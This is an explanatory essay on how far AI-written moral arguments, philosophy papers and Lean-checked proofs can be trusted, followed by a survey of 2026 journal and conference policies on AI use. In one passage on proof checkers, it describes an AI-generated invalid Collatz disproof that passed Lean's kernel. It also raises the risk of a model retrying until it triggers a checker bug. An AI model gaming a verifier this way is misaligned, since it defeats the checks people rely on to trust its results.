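Some models also responded to features of the prompt that should not matter. They cooperated much less when the researchers described the measure in terms of differences between the players instead of similarities. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to similarity scores that were random noise.

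### Moral advice that people rate highly

Most studies of models' ethical arguments ask people how good the arguments seem. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution in Scientific American because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

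The raters in that study were members of the public, who might miss a subtle flaw. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) also recruited business students and 17 experts, mostly academics and a few clergy. They used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. None of the 187 raters knew who had written each reply.

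Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time found the two sources about equally useful. Those who saw both chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only eleven made this comparison. Their result is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 75%, so it does not show whether experts prefer either source.

Meincke and colleagues then tested how much such judgments depend on the apparent source. They divided 642 other people into three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and chose a human adviser over an AI 72.6% of the time. The other two groups read both Appiah's advice and the AI's, and chose Appiah's 53.2% of the time when the advice was labelled and 46.3% when it was not. These two groups read the same texts, so the difference must come from the labels or from chance. *A moral Turing test* also found that people agreed more with moral justifications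 they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults compared explanations by GPT-4 and by university students of why certain acts were wrong or acceptable, and rated GPT-4's more highly. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the way the answers were written. If so, the ratings measured the quality of GPT-4's writing more than the quality of its reasoning.

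Even if raters ignored style and source, their ratings would not show that an argument is sound. None of these studies asked raters to identify the premises and check the inference. Two pieces of advice can both seem thoughtful and useful while recommending incompatible actions. The answers in Appiah's column are not known to be correct either, so raters' preference for a model's advice over his does not show that the model is right about any of the dilemmas.

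### Mistaking a model for Daniel Dennett

An older experiment, described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), tested whether experts could recognize a particular philosopher's work. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 additional training on the writings of Daniel Dennett, known for his work on consciousness and free will. They put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model, then asked 25 experts on Dennett's work to pick out his answers.

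The experts picked Dennett's own answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's.

GPT-3 could not reliably carry out a long argument, so the result shows that a model can write convincing short answers without that ability. The experts judged whether an answer sounded like Dennett, not whether it was true. Many philosophers think Dennett was wrong about consciousness, and if they are right, an answer that perfectly imitated his views on it would also be wrong.

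### A fluent argument with a gap

The following passage is invented. It shows how an argument can read well and still fail:

> Respecting people means giving them what they want. We learn what people want from what they choose. An app that offers its users whatever they are most likely to choose therefore respects them.

The passage is clear and contains no invented facts or sources. Its argument, written out, is:

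1. An app that gives its users what they want respects them.
2. What users want is whatever they are most likely to choose.
3. Therefore, an app that gives its users whatever they are most likely to choose respects them.

The conclusion follows if "want" means the same thing in both premises. But "want" can mean at least two things, as the example of a smoker trying to quit shows.

| Meaning of "want" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
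|---|---|---|
| Would endorse on reflection | Plausible | False, because the smoker is likely to choose a cigarette but would not endorse that choice |
| Is likely to choose | Disputed, because it implies that offering the smoker cigarettes is respectful | True by definition |

The passage is persuasive because a reader can take "want" in the first sense in premise 1 and in the second sense in premise 2. Each premise then seems true, but together they don't support the conclusion. Premise 1 is about what a user would endorse on reflection, and the conclusion is about what the user is likely to choose. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the user would endorse on reflection everything they are likely to choose. The smoker is a counterexample to that premise.

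Someone might reply that respecting people just means deferring to the choices they actually make. That would defend premise 1 on the second meaning, but the argument would then rest on a controversial view of respect that isn't stated in the passage. The passage contains either an error or a hidden assumption, depending on which reading the author intended, and if a model wrote it, there may be no author to ask.

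A model can also introduce such a shift while editing. If an author writes "endorse" in one sentence and "choose" in the next, a model asked to smooth the prose might replace both with "want". The author may not notice, because even experts probably lack a good sense of everything that shapes their choice of words, according to an argument in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026).

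### Answers that change with the wording

Researchers can test a model's consistency without knowing the right answer. If the model gives different verdicts on the same dilemma when only the wording changes, at least one verdict is not based on the merits of the case.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral beliefs could not be accepted, because those studies had not separated a preference for an option from a preference for its label or position.

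PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models favored inaction over action more strongly than people did. The models were also biased toward one of the two answers "yes" and "no", while people were not. A model biased toward one answer can give opposite advice depending on whether the user asks about doing something or about not doing it.

Newer models may be more consistent, but a model that always confused two meanings of "want" would pass every consistency test and still be wrong.

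### Agreement with human judges

Another test is whether a model's verdicts on arguments match people's. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) used 1,271 short arguments on 20 debate topics. People recruited online had judged which argument in each of 13,952 pairs was better in its logic, persuasiveness or contribution to resolving the disagreement. Twelve open-weight models judged the same pairs three times each, answering "A", "B" or "Tie".

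To turn these comparisons into a ranking, Ocampo and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument i a strength γᵢ and estimates the probability that argument i beats argument j as

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Llama-70B, when shown three examples from the same topic, produced the best ranking. That ranking had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

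The paper describes the model's agreement with people on individual pairs as moderate, with a kappa of 0.493. Kappa is meant to measure agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The paper's own baselines make its kappa hard to take at face value.

| Method | Agreement with people | Reported kappa |
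|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B with examples | 52.9% | 0.493 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 46.9% | 0.427 |
| Answering at random | 35.8% | 0.286 |

By the usual formula, a rule that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0, because all its agreement with people is due to chance. People chose A in about 47% of comparisons, B in about 40% and a tie in the rest. If Llama-70B used the three answers in the same proportions, chance agreement would be about 40% and its kappa about 0.22, which is usually considered only fair agreement. The best model agreed with people 6 percentage points more often than a rule that always chooses A, whatever the arguments.

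People's answers are also a weak standard here. Only one person judged each pair, so Ocampo and colleagues could not measure how often two people would agree, and the judges did not need to know any logic. The models tested are well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model that noticed more fallacies might agree less with these judges and so score lower.

### Agreement with expert reviewers

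The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and other social sciences, offers a better comparison. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Pro evaluate 45 of these papers using the experts' instructions. The experts and the model both rated each paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria and wrote a critique.

GPT-5 Pro's ratings of overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average ratings. An average is less noisy than a single rating, so Klotzbücher and colleagues adjusted this figure to 0.44 to make it comparable with the correlation between two individual experts, which was 0.43. By this measure, the model agreed with an expert about as well as another expert would. But the figure for experts is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.66.

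GPT-5 Pro compared less well with experts on Pearson correlation, which also depends on how far apart the ratings are. The correlation was 0.34 between the model and the experts' average, and 0.57 between individual experts. The model also gave papers fewer very high or very low marks, which fits this result. On average, it rated papers 6.4 points higher than the experts did.

The criterion closest to soundness is logic and communication. Two experts' ratings on it had a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the experts' average and were 9.6 points higher. Because the experts agreed so little, matching their level of agreement is not a demanding test, and it is unclear how much their ratings reflect the quality of a paper's reasoning.

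Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) illustrates why a correlation can mislead. GPT-4o and an older model rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations that 940 people had also judged. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models rated good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse, which left the order of the situations mostly unchanged and so kept the correlation high.

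The critiques may be more useful to an author than the scores. GPT-5 Pro's critiques of some papers included nearly all the concerns that the experts shared, but its critiques of others omitted important ones or included issues that no expert had mentioned. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, matched the concerns, so these results also depend partly on how well a model did that. Klotzbücher and colleagues recommend using models to supplement expert reviewers, not to replace them. Most of the papers also make claims that can be compared with data, which makes them quite unlike philosophy.

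### Anticipating objections

Philosophers can use a model's objections without trusting it to judge the argument. Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025) recommend this for students in *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*. Proleptic reasoning means anticipating objections to an argument and answering them. A student gives the model a draft, asks it to play devil's advocate, and decides whether each objection succeeds.

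In their own trial, Kudina and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an essay about virtue. The response identified an assumption the essay had not argued for, that people need temptation to develop self-control, and raised the possibility that repeatedly resisting temptation might instead wear down willpower. This objection was not in the essay. Kudina and colleagues add that philosophers would recognize it, though it might be new to a student, and that getting useful results took three attempts and some changes to the prompt.

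Kudina and colleagues compare a model to a drunk tutor, "always authoritative and usually correct", but they did not measure how often its objections were good. Their evidence consists of examples from their classes, where students also caught models inventing academic references. They think models are best at producing common objections, because models learn from what people have often written. A model's objection is therefore a useful prompt for further thought, but a model's failure to find one is only weak evidence that an original argument is sound, because the argument's main weakness may not appear in any existing text.

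Asking many people to use the same model does not solve this. In a colleague's critical thinking class, many students who put in little effort handed in essays with the same structure and flaws, because the free version of ChatGPT had given them nearly identical answers. A teacher who saw only the essays might have mistaken the similarity for independent agreement.

Noichl's 2024 prize essay, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, reports a similar lack of variety. In informal tests, models of that time mostly repeated familiar positions when they debated philosophy with one another, and had trouble staying consistent through a long argument. Noichl had more success using GPT-4o to map existing debates. The model extracted 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and recorded whether the author argued for or against each one. This use is safer than asking for a new argument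 because a reader can check each entry against the passage it came from.

To show how uneven models' abilities were, Noichl also wrote in the essay that they could not reliably tell him which European countries begin with Q. A few weeks later, OpenAI's new o1-preview model proofread the final draft and pointed out that there are none. Noichl acknowledged the correction in a footnote and added that the essay's arguments still held.

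## Whether an argument can be relied on if no person understands it

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had read all of it. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, notes that even Levent Alpöge had not yet mastered the argument when releasing it. Some people think such a proof deserves little trust, and others think it is not a proof at all, for reasons that predate language models.

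### The 1979 argument

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other work. If the theorem survives all this, mathematicians come to accept it as true.

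In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs and checked them, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group began to reconsider only after a third group found a new proof that supported the American result.

The paper's target was program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software does what it should. Its argument is roughly this:

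1. People become confident in a theorem by reading, restating and using it.
2. Formal verifications are too long and tedious for people to read in this way.
3. Therefore, formal verifications cannot make people confident in what they verify.

The conclusion follows only if reading and reuse are the only good sources of confidence. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, suggests that they are not. According to Fukui's history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined some 250 pages with three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were reportedly only "99% certain" and could not check all the computations. Hales and others then wrote a formal proof. A computer finished checking it in 2014 and so certified the result, which the referees had been unable to do.

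The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied to the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, credits it with excellent observations but thinks it drew the wrong conclusions about program verification. His assessment seems fair. People read, criticize and reuse Lean's kernel and Mathlib's definitions, and this scrutiny supports every proof the kernel accepts. Mathematicians still need a social process, but they no longer have to repeat it for every line of every proof.

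### Specification, regress and utility

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three authors, returned to the subject after OpenAI's October 2026 release. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that models now produce proofs at almost no cost, but mathematicians have no more time to read them than before. They make three objections to relying on Lean to check the proofs instead, which they call specification, regress and utility.

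Specification is the problem of whether the formal definitions mean what they should. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Euler took it for granted that a solid has no holes or cavities. Without that assumption, the formula is false:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
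| Cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

Mathematicians took another hundred years to find a definition that excluded cases such as picture frames. But Euler's proof was informal and had human readers, so the example counts at least as much against informal proof. If Euler had had to define his terms formally, and his definition had included picture frames, no sound proof checker would have accepted a proof of the formula. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal proofs of truly interesting theorems will always fail because the definitions keep changing. But Anthropic had already announced a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem in September.

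Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make a better case for the same worry in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, and trace it to the philosopher James Fetzer. Suppose we want a program to check that a formal statement means the same as an informal question. A program can compare only formal texts, so someone must first write a formal version of the question. Someone must then check that this version means the same as the question, which is the original problem again. So at some point a person has to judge whether a formal text means what it should.

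That judgment can require little reading but rare expertise. Kallel and El Louadi found that the statements made up only 0.26% of the Lean code for OpenAI's ten results of August 2026. But those statements relied on 218 definitions written for the purpose instead of Mathlib's. The disputed statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture takes only 223 lines. It does include the condition on infinite conjugacy classes, defined in the standard way, but few people have the expertise to check its other definitions. OpenAI's records list the code as reviewed by an AI agent. The specification objection therefore applies fully to a new definition that no specialist has checked, but hardly at all to Mathlib's one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

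The regress objection is that someone has to check the checker. DeMillo and Lipton say a reader must trust the model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that inspecting a program is not enough, because the software used to build it may be corrupt. They also report that in summer 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The independent kernel nanoda also failed to detect the error.

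*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that nobody needs to trust a proof that a model proposes, because the kernel will reject it if it is incorrect. People still have to trust the kernel and the software and hardware that run it. Other kernels can check the same proof, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, and a presentation from Lean (2026) notes that anyone can build another. But the Collatz case shows that two kernels can miss the same error. The danger is also greater with models than with people, because a model that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something may trigger a bug that an honest mathematician never would.

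Still, the regress also affects informal proofs, since, as Fukui points out, the only check on referees was more referees. Although the objection shows that a kernel can't provide complete certainty, it doesn't follow that a proof checked by several kernels is less reliable than one read by two referees.

DeMillo and Lipton's utility objection is that even a correct proof is of limited use if people can't read it, because it tells them only whether it has been verified. A readable proof also teaches techniques that people can use on other problems.

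Knowing only that a statement is true can still be valuable. Many theorems in number theory begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians could assert their conclusions outright if they knew that it was. DeMillo and Lipton rightly reply that these conditional theorems are valid already, but nobody yet knows whether their conclusions are true.

An unreadable proof may also be made readable later. Five days after Alpöge's release, a version appeared with 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer than the original. There is also a 265-page guide to the argument, although it leaves thirteen of the required hypotheses unproved. Fukui calls the remaining work an "understanding debt", meaning that mathematicians need to do it to use the ideas elsewhere, not to establish that the theorem is true.

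### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argued in December 2026 that understanding is part of what makes something a proof. Their argument can be put this way:

1. A proof is something mathematicians can share and understand, so that each of them can see that the theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it.
2. Nobody can yet understand the Riemann code in this way.
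3. Therefore, the code is not yet a proof.

This argument is valid, and the dispute is over the definition in its first line. But a definition of "proof" can't make the theorem less certain. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the organizations that certified the result as having "full confidence" that it is correct. The quotation and the title can both be accurate, because people can be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why.

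Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) lists these as two separate purposes of a proof. The mathematician William Thurston gave priority to understanding, and Collas (2026) quotes his view that mathematicians produce "human understanding". On that view, Alpöge's code serves only part of the purpose of a proof. But someone who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis to bound an error term can accept De Toffoli and Duede's definition and still rely on the theorem.

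The requirement that people need not take anyone's word is harder to apply. A reader who has only heard that the proof passed is relying on testimony, but a person who runs the proof checker's kernel on their own computer is relying on an instrument, as an astronomer relies on a telescope. That person has good reason to believe the theorem, even with no idea why it is true.

Mathematicians also rely on informal proofs that they have not read. Fukui's main example is the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee read all of it. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one case remained open until 2004, when two of them settled it in a proof of more than 1,200 pages. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians trust one another in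 practice, but for them the important thing is that anyone could, in principle, go back and check.

The classification shows that a person can reasonably rely on a proof without reading it. But somebody understood each part of the classification, so it doesn't show that a proof is reliable when nobody has understood it, and it is not quite a precedent for the Riemann proof. The reliability of the Riemann proof depends entirely on the kernels.

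Human understanding is not always reliable either. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky discovered, years after publication, that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. He thought the error had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail, and he spent his last years working on foundations for computer-checked mathematics. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, passed peer review and appeared in a journal in 2021. By then, two leading mathematicians had reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair, and the wider community has not accepted the proof.

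### What the author's identity tells a reader

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics, also describes submitting a failed sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the error, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake, and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean with the help of AI.

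When Fukui did so, the kernel accepted many of the steps, but the last one required a claim that the manuscript had not proved. The manuscript had shown that a certain polynomial was not the square of another polynomial, and had treated this as proof that the polynomial's values could never be squares. This does not follow. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square.

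The reviewer had predicted failure from the record of similar submissions, without finding anything wrong in this one. Lean's check would have given the same result whoever had written the argument. Both the record and the check are legitimate evidence, and the record matters most when no check is available.

It is usually unavailable in philosophy. In July 2026 Daily Nous reported an argument by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel for rejecting AI-written submissions:

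1. Readers have too little time and expertise to check everything they read.
2. An expert's decision to write something is evidence that it deserves attention.
3. A text generated by a model lacks this evidence, even if the words are identical.
4. Therefore, readers have less reason to give the model's text their attention.

Schwitzgebel's argument is about which papers to read and how far to trust them before finishing the check. He concedes that "a sound argument is a sound argument", so it is no objection that soundness does not depend on the author. A reader who had verified every step and premise would no longer need to know who wrote the paper.

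In the comments, the philosopher Dale Miller objected that publication in a top journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic longer than any reviewer.

Who is right depends on how well journals tell good papers from bad ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of experts' submissions and 5% of models' submissions are good, and that a journal accepts 60% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. Then 72% of the experts' published papers are good, but only 24% of the models' are. If the journal accepts only 1% of bad papers, the figures rise to 96% and 76%. Stricter review makes authorship matter less, as Miller argued, but the experts' published papers are still more likely to be good.

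Another commenter, Meme, had asked Claude to complete some half-written papers and found some of the reasoning in the results hard to follow. Meme would have assumed that a difficult passage in a philosopher's paper made sense and was worth the effort, but had no confidence that there was anything to understand in Claude's text.

Readers may not know whether a text was written with AI assistance. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, although the figure depends on the detection software and its settings.

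### Truths or understanding

Schwitzgebel's argument leaves open whether a philosophical paper could be valuable even if nobody had thought it through. Philosophers argued about this in August 2026, when *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein says that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors.

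In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Dan Kaufman argues against the idea that philosophers are building a "pile of truths" and that it therefore does not matter how they reach them. He argues that philosophers have disagreed about every major question for millennia and will never converge. He sees philosophy as more like literature than science, with its value lying in people's distinctive perspectives and their conversations with one another, which a model cannot replace.

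David Wallace replied that the record looks so bad because of a selection effect. Whether matter consists of atoms was once a philosophical question, but it became a scientific one as people made progress on it. Another participant argued that if philosophy has no truths to discover, not even small ones such as "this theory has that unexpected consequence", it is unclear why anyone should do it. If it does have such truths, the participant said, a capable enough AI system should help to find them. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero took a middle position, saying that philosophers may not know which theory of mind is correct but do know which objections each theory faces, and that models could help them map those objections.

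Much of the disagreement comes from conflating different kinds of value. Wallace asked whether Daniel Dennett's book on free will, *Elbow Room*, is valuable mainly for its effect on readers or for the process that led Dennett to write it. If the effect on readers is what matters, a model could do philosophy by writing an equally good book, though Wallace does not expect that soon. Another commenter added that authors and readers can reasonably answer differently. An author who uses a model may miss the understanding gained by working out an argument, even if readers get just as much from the result.

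But readers have to understand the result too. News For Wombats' *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026) quotes Eric Schliesser's prediction that models will eventually edit, referee and summarize philosophy papers and be "effectively the only ones actually reading them". Such papers might contain truths, but no person would understand anything better because of them. Strohmaier's *AI for Philosophy* (2026), by contrast, welcomes a future in which AI systems drive a significant share of philosophical research.

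### The case for openly AI-written philosophy

In February 2026 the philosopher Brian Earp published *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship*, a blog post that Claude Opus 4.6 had mostly written, with little prompting or editing. Earp (2026) discloses this at the top and describes his own role as something like editorship, or "schmauthorship". The post argues that people also write fluent nonsense, including much of the criticism of AI, so AI-assisted work should be compared with what people would realistically have produced without it. On this view, invented facts are a known risk to manage, like measurement error in science.

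This is the right comparison. Mathematicians can begin to make it because they have some estimates of how often papers of either kind contain errors. Philosophers have no such estimates, so Earp's standard does not yet favor either side. Disclosure at least lets readers decide how much to check.

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, go further and argue that philosophy journals should judge papers by their quality, whoever or whatever wrote them. They imagine Bob, who writes an excellent paper in his sleep. The editors accept it before reading the cover letter in which Bob explains how he wrote it. They expect most people to say that the journal should still publish it.

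The example assumes that the paper is excellent, but an editor with a real submission has to find that out. Schwitzgebel could agree that the journal should publish Bob's paper and still give less time to a thousand other papers that people claim to have written in their sleep. Eva and colleagues' proposal partly meets this concern. A person would have to sponsor each AI-written paper, check it as they would their own, and vouch for it, and journals would limit the number of such submissions. If the sponsor had really checked the paper, their word would supply some of the evidence that Schwitzgebel says is missing.

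### Arguments without a kernel

The reply that a kernel removes the need to trust the prover applies only partly to philosophy. A computer can check what follows from the premises, as with Gödel's ontological argument, and this covers some of the small truths in the August exchange. But people still have to decide whether to accept the premises, and they can't judge a premise they don't understand. In the Leiter Reports discussion, a mathematician who works in AI added that developers can train models on mathematics with automatic checks, often by converting answers into Lean, but have nothing comparable for philosophy. As the commenter understands it, having a second model judge the essays helps only a little.

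People already rely on proofs they have not read, but this depends on agreement among experts. A physicist can use a theorem from an unfamiliar field because specialists in that field would agree on whether it is true. Specialists on free will disagree, so a reader who wants to defer to them must choose which ones, and that choice largely determines the conclusion. Deferring to philosophers works better on matters where they agree, such as whether a derivation in logic is valid.

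In philosophy, as in mathematics, whether an argument is sound does not depend on who wrote it, but readers still need a way to tell which arguments are sound. They can check a short argument themselves by writing out its premises and looking for a counterexample or a word that changes meaning. For a long argument, they rely more on knowing whether someone competent has thought it through.

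## Rules adopted by journals, conferences and reviewers

Models have made papers much faster to write, but reviewers need as long as before to read them. In 2026 some conferences responded by limiting how many papers a person could submit and asking authors to show that they understood their work. Some journals restricted the use of models or made authors disclose it, and some reviewers began refusing papers that seemed AI-written. Most of these rules are meant to save reviewers' time or make someone answerable for a paper, so they reduce errors only indirectly.

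### Limits on the number of papers

STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, adopted the most extensive new rules for its 2027 edition. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI now makes it possible for authors to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The 99-member program committee expected more papers than it could discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their results. It described the rules as experiments.

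The committee had already seen submissions grow at other conferences. SODA and ITCS also cover theoretical computer science, and ICLR covers machine learning.

| Conference | Submissions compared with the previous edition |
|---|---|
| SODA 2027 | Up 50% |
| ITCS 2027 | Up 66% |
| ICLR 2027 | Up from 20,000 to 60,000 |
| STOC 2027 | Up from about 800 to 1,665 |

STOC allows each person to be an author on at most five submissions. The committee had forecast 1,200 to 1,600 papers, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665, which is more than forecast, though there might have been even more without the limit.

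A limit of this kind works only if a few people are responsible for much of the growth. A limit of five papers per person removes 500 papers if 100 people would each have submitted ten of their own, but none if 1,000 newcomers each submit one. The public list includes authors' names, so anyone can count how many people reached the limit.

The limit can also penalize productive groups. A professor who has written a paper with each of six students has to leave one paper out, even if all six are good. Authors can ask the committee's chair for an exception. AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning, set a looser limit of 12.

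Limiting how many papers an author can submit gives referees more time for each paper but does not detect errors. An author with ten AI-written proofs and a limit of five submissions will presumably choose the five that look best, and some of those may be persuasive but wrong.

STOC also ended anonymous submission and now posts every paper publicly under its authors' names. The committee wants authors to take responsibility for their work and to submit finished papers instead of rushed drafts. Specialists outside the committee could catch any kind of error and report it before the decisions on February 1, 2027. But most of the 1,665 papers will probably have few outside readers, and referees can be less careful with a well-known author's paper, as Voevodsky thought had happened with his own work.

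### Asking authors to explain their work

Every STOC submission also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how the authors overcame the hardest parts. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but a listed author must give the talk on camera. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

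Reviewers may reject a paper because its recorded talk is poor, without considering the mathematics, but they don't have to watch the talk. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member, in addition to the time spent checking proofs.

The requirement could expose an author who has not read the paper. Because the author is supposed to explain the proof's hardest step, it might also reveal a proof that skips that step, a common complaint among First Proof's referees. It is much less likely to reveal a subtle error, because an author who hasn't noticed that a cited theorem has exceptions can still explain the wrong proof clearly and confidently.

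Authors can also rehearse, and a model can write their script. Nobody can question them during a recording. The committee was worried about speakers who can't answer questions, and a short live conversation would test that more directly, but it would be hard to arrange for 1,665 papers. The video also disadvantages good mathematicians who speak badly.

Reviewers still judge mainly the written paper. STOC's call for papers requires proofs complete enough for readers to verify the main claims, but the committee doesn't promise to read past the first twelve pages after the title page. An error on page 40 could therefore go undetected in both the video and the review.

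### Restricting what models may do

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) adopted a much stricter policy in October 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026) describes the policy as precautionary. Philosophers have not agreed on the proper use of AI, and the journal considers it less risky to be too restrictive than too permissive. It also regards philosophy as work done "by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding and not merely at producing truths.

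| Use of a model | STOC 2027 | BJPS |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying an argument or proof | Allowed if disclosed | Strongly discouraged, and may lead to rejection without review |
| Polishing the author's prose | Allowed, with no disclosure needed for minor edits | Strongly discouraged, and authors must declare it |
| Helping a referee assess a paper | Allowed with the author's consent | Forbidden |

BJPS authors may use AI to compile a preliminary reading list and, in some technical work, to write code for formal models. They must declare every use in a statement after the abstract. For anything more complicated than translation, they must also list the tools, the dates of use and their exact prompts. The journal may retract a paper if it discovers undeclared use.

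Readers could use the prompts to see whether the author asked a model to defend a thesis or to find out whether it was true. A defense written on request is weak evidence for the thesis. Discouraging AI editing could also prevent some errors, since a model can blur two meanings of a key term when it smooths the prose. The policy does not prevent equivocations that philosophers introduce themselves. It may also exclude sound arguments because a model produced them, which fits the journal's view of philosophy but does not make its papers more reliable.

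The strongest objection to the BJPS policy is that it gives authors a reason to hide their use of language models. An author who admits that a model suggested the paper's central distinction risks immediate rejection, while one who says nothing risks retraction only if someone finds out. BJPS also forbids referees and editors to upload manuscripts to AI systems, including Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. This protects confidentiality, but the journal must then rely mostly on authors' honesty.

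FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, by contrast relaxed its rules the following week. The 2026 edition banned AI-generated text and allowed only disclosed help with grammar, fluency and formatting. For 2027, authors may use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the paper (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

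### How often authors disclose

Disclosure rules work only if authors follow them. The widely repeated figure that about 0.1% of papers since 2023 disclose the use of AI comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), which studied 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, nearly always one that allowed AI and required disclosure. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed using AI to help with writing.

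That is the share of all papers, including those whose authors used no AI, so it doesn't show how many AI users complied. He and Bu estimated AI use from statistical traces in the papers' wording. For early 2025, they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. The disclosure rate had by then risen to 0.43%, which implies that about 17% of papers showed such signs. The method works only for large groups of papers and can't distinguish polishing from heavier use.

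The 0.1% figure is probably too low. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but many journals ask authors to put them in a separate section before the references, and a few collect them in a cover letter or submission form. The sample also contained too many papers from open-access publishers, because those were easier to download.

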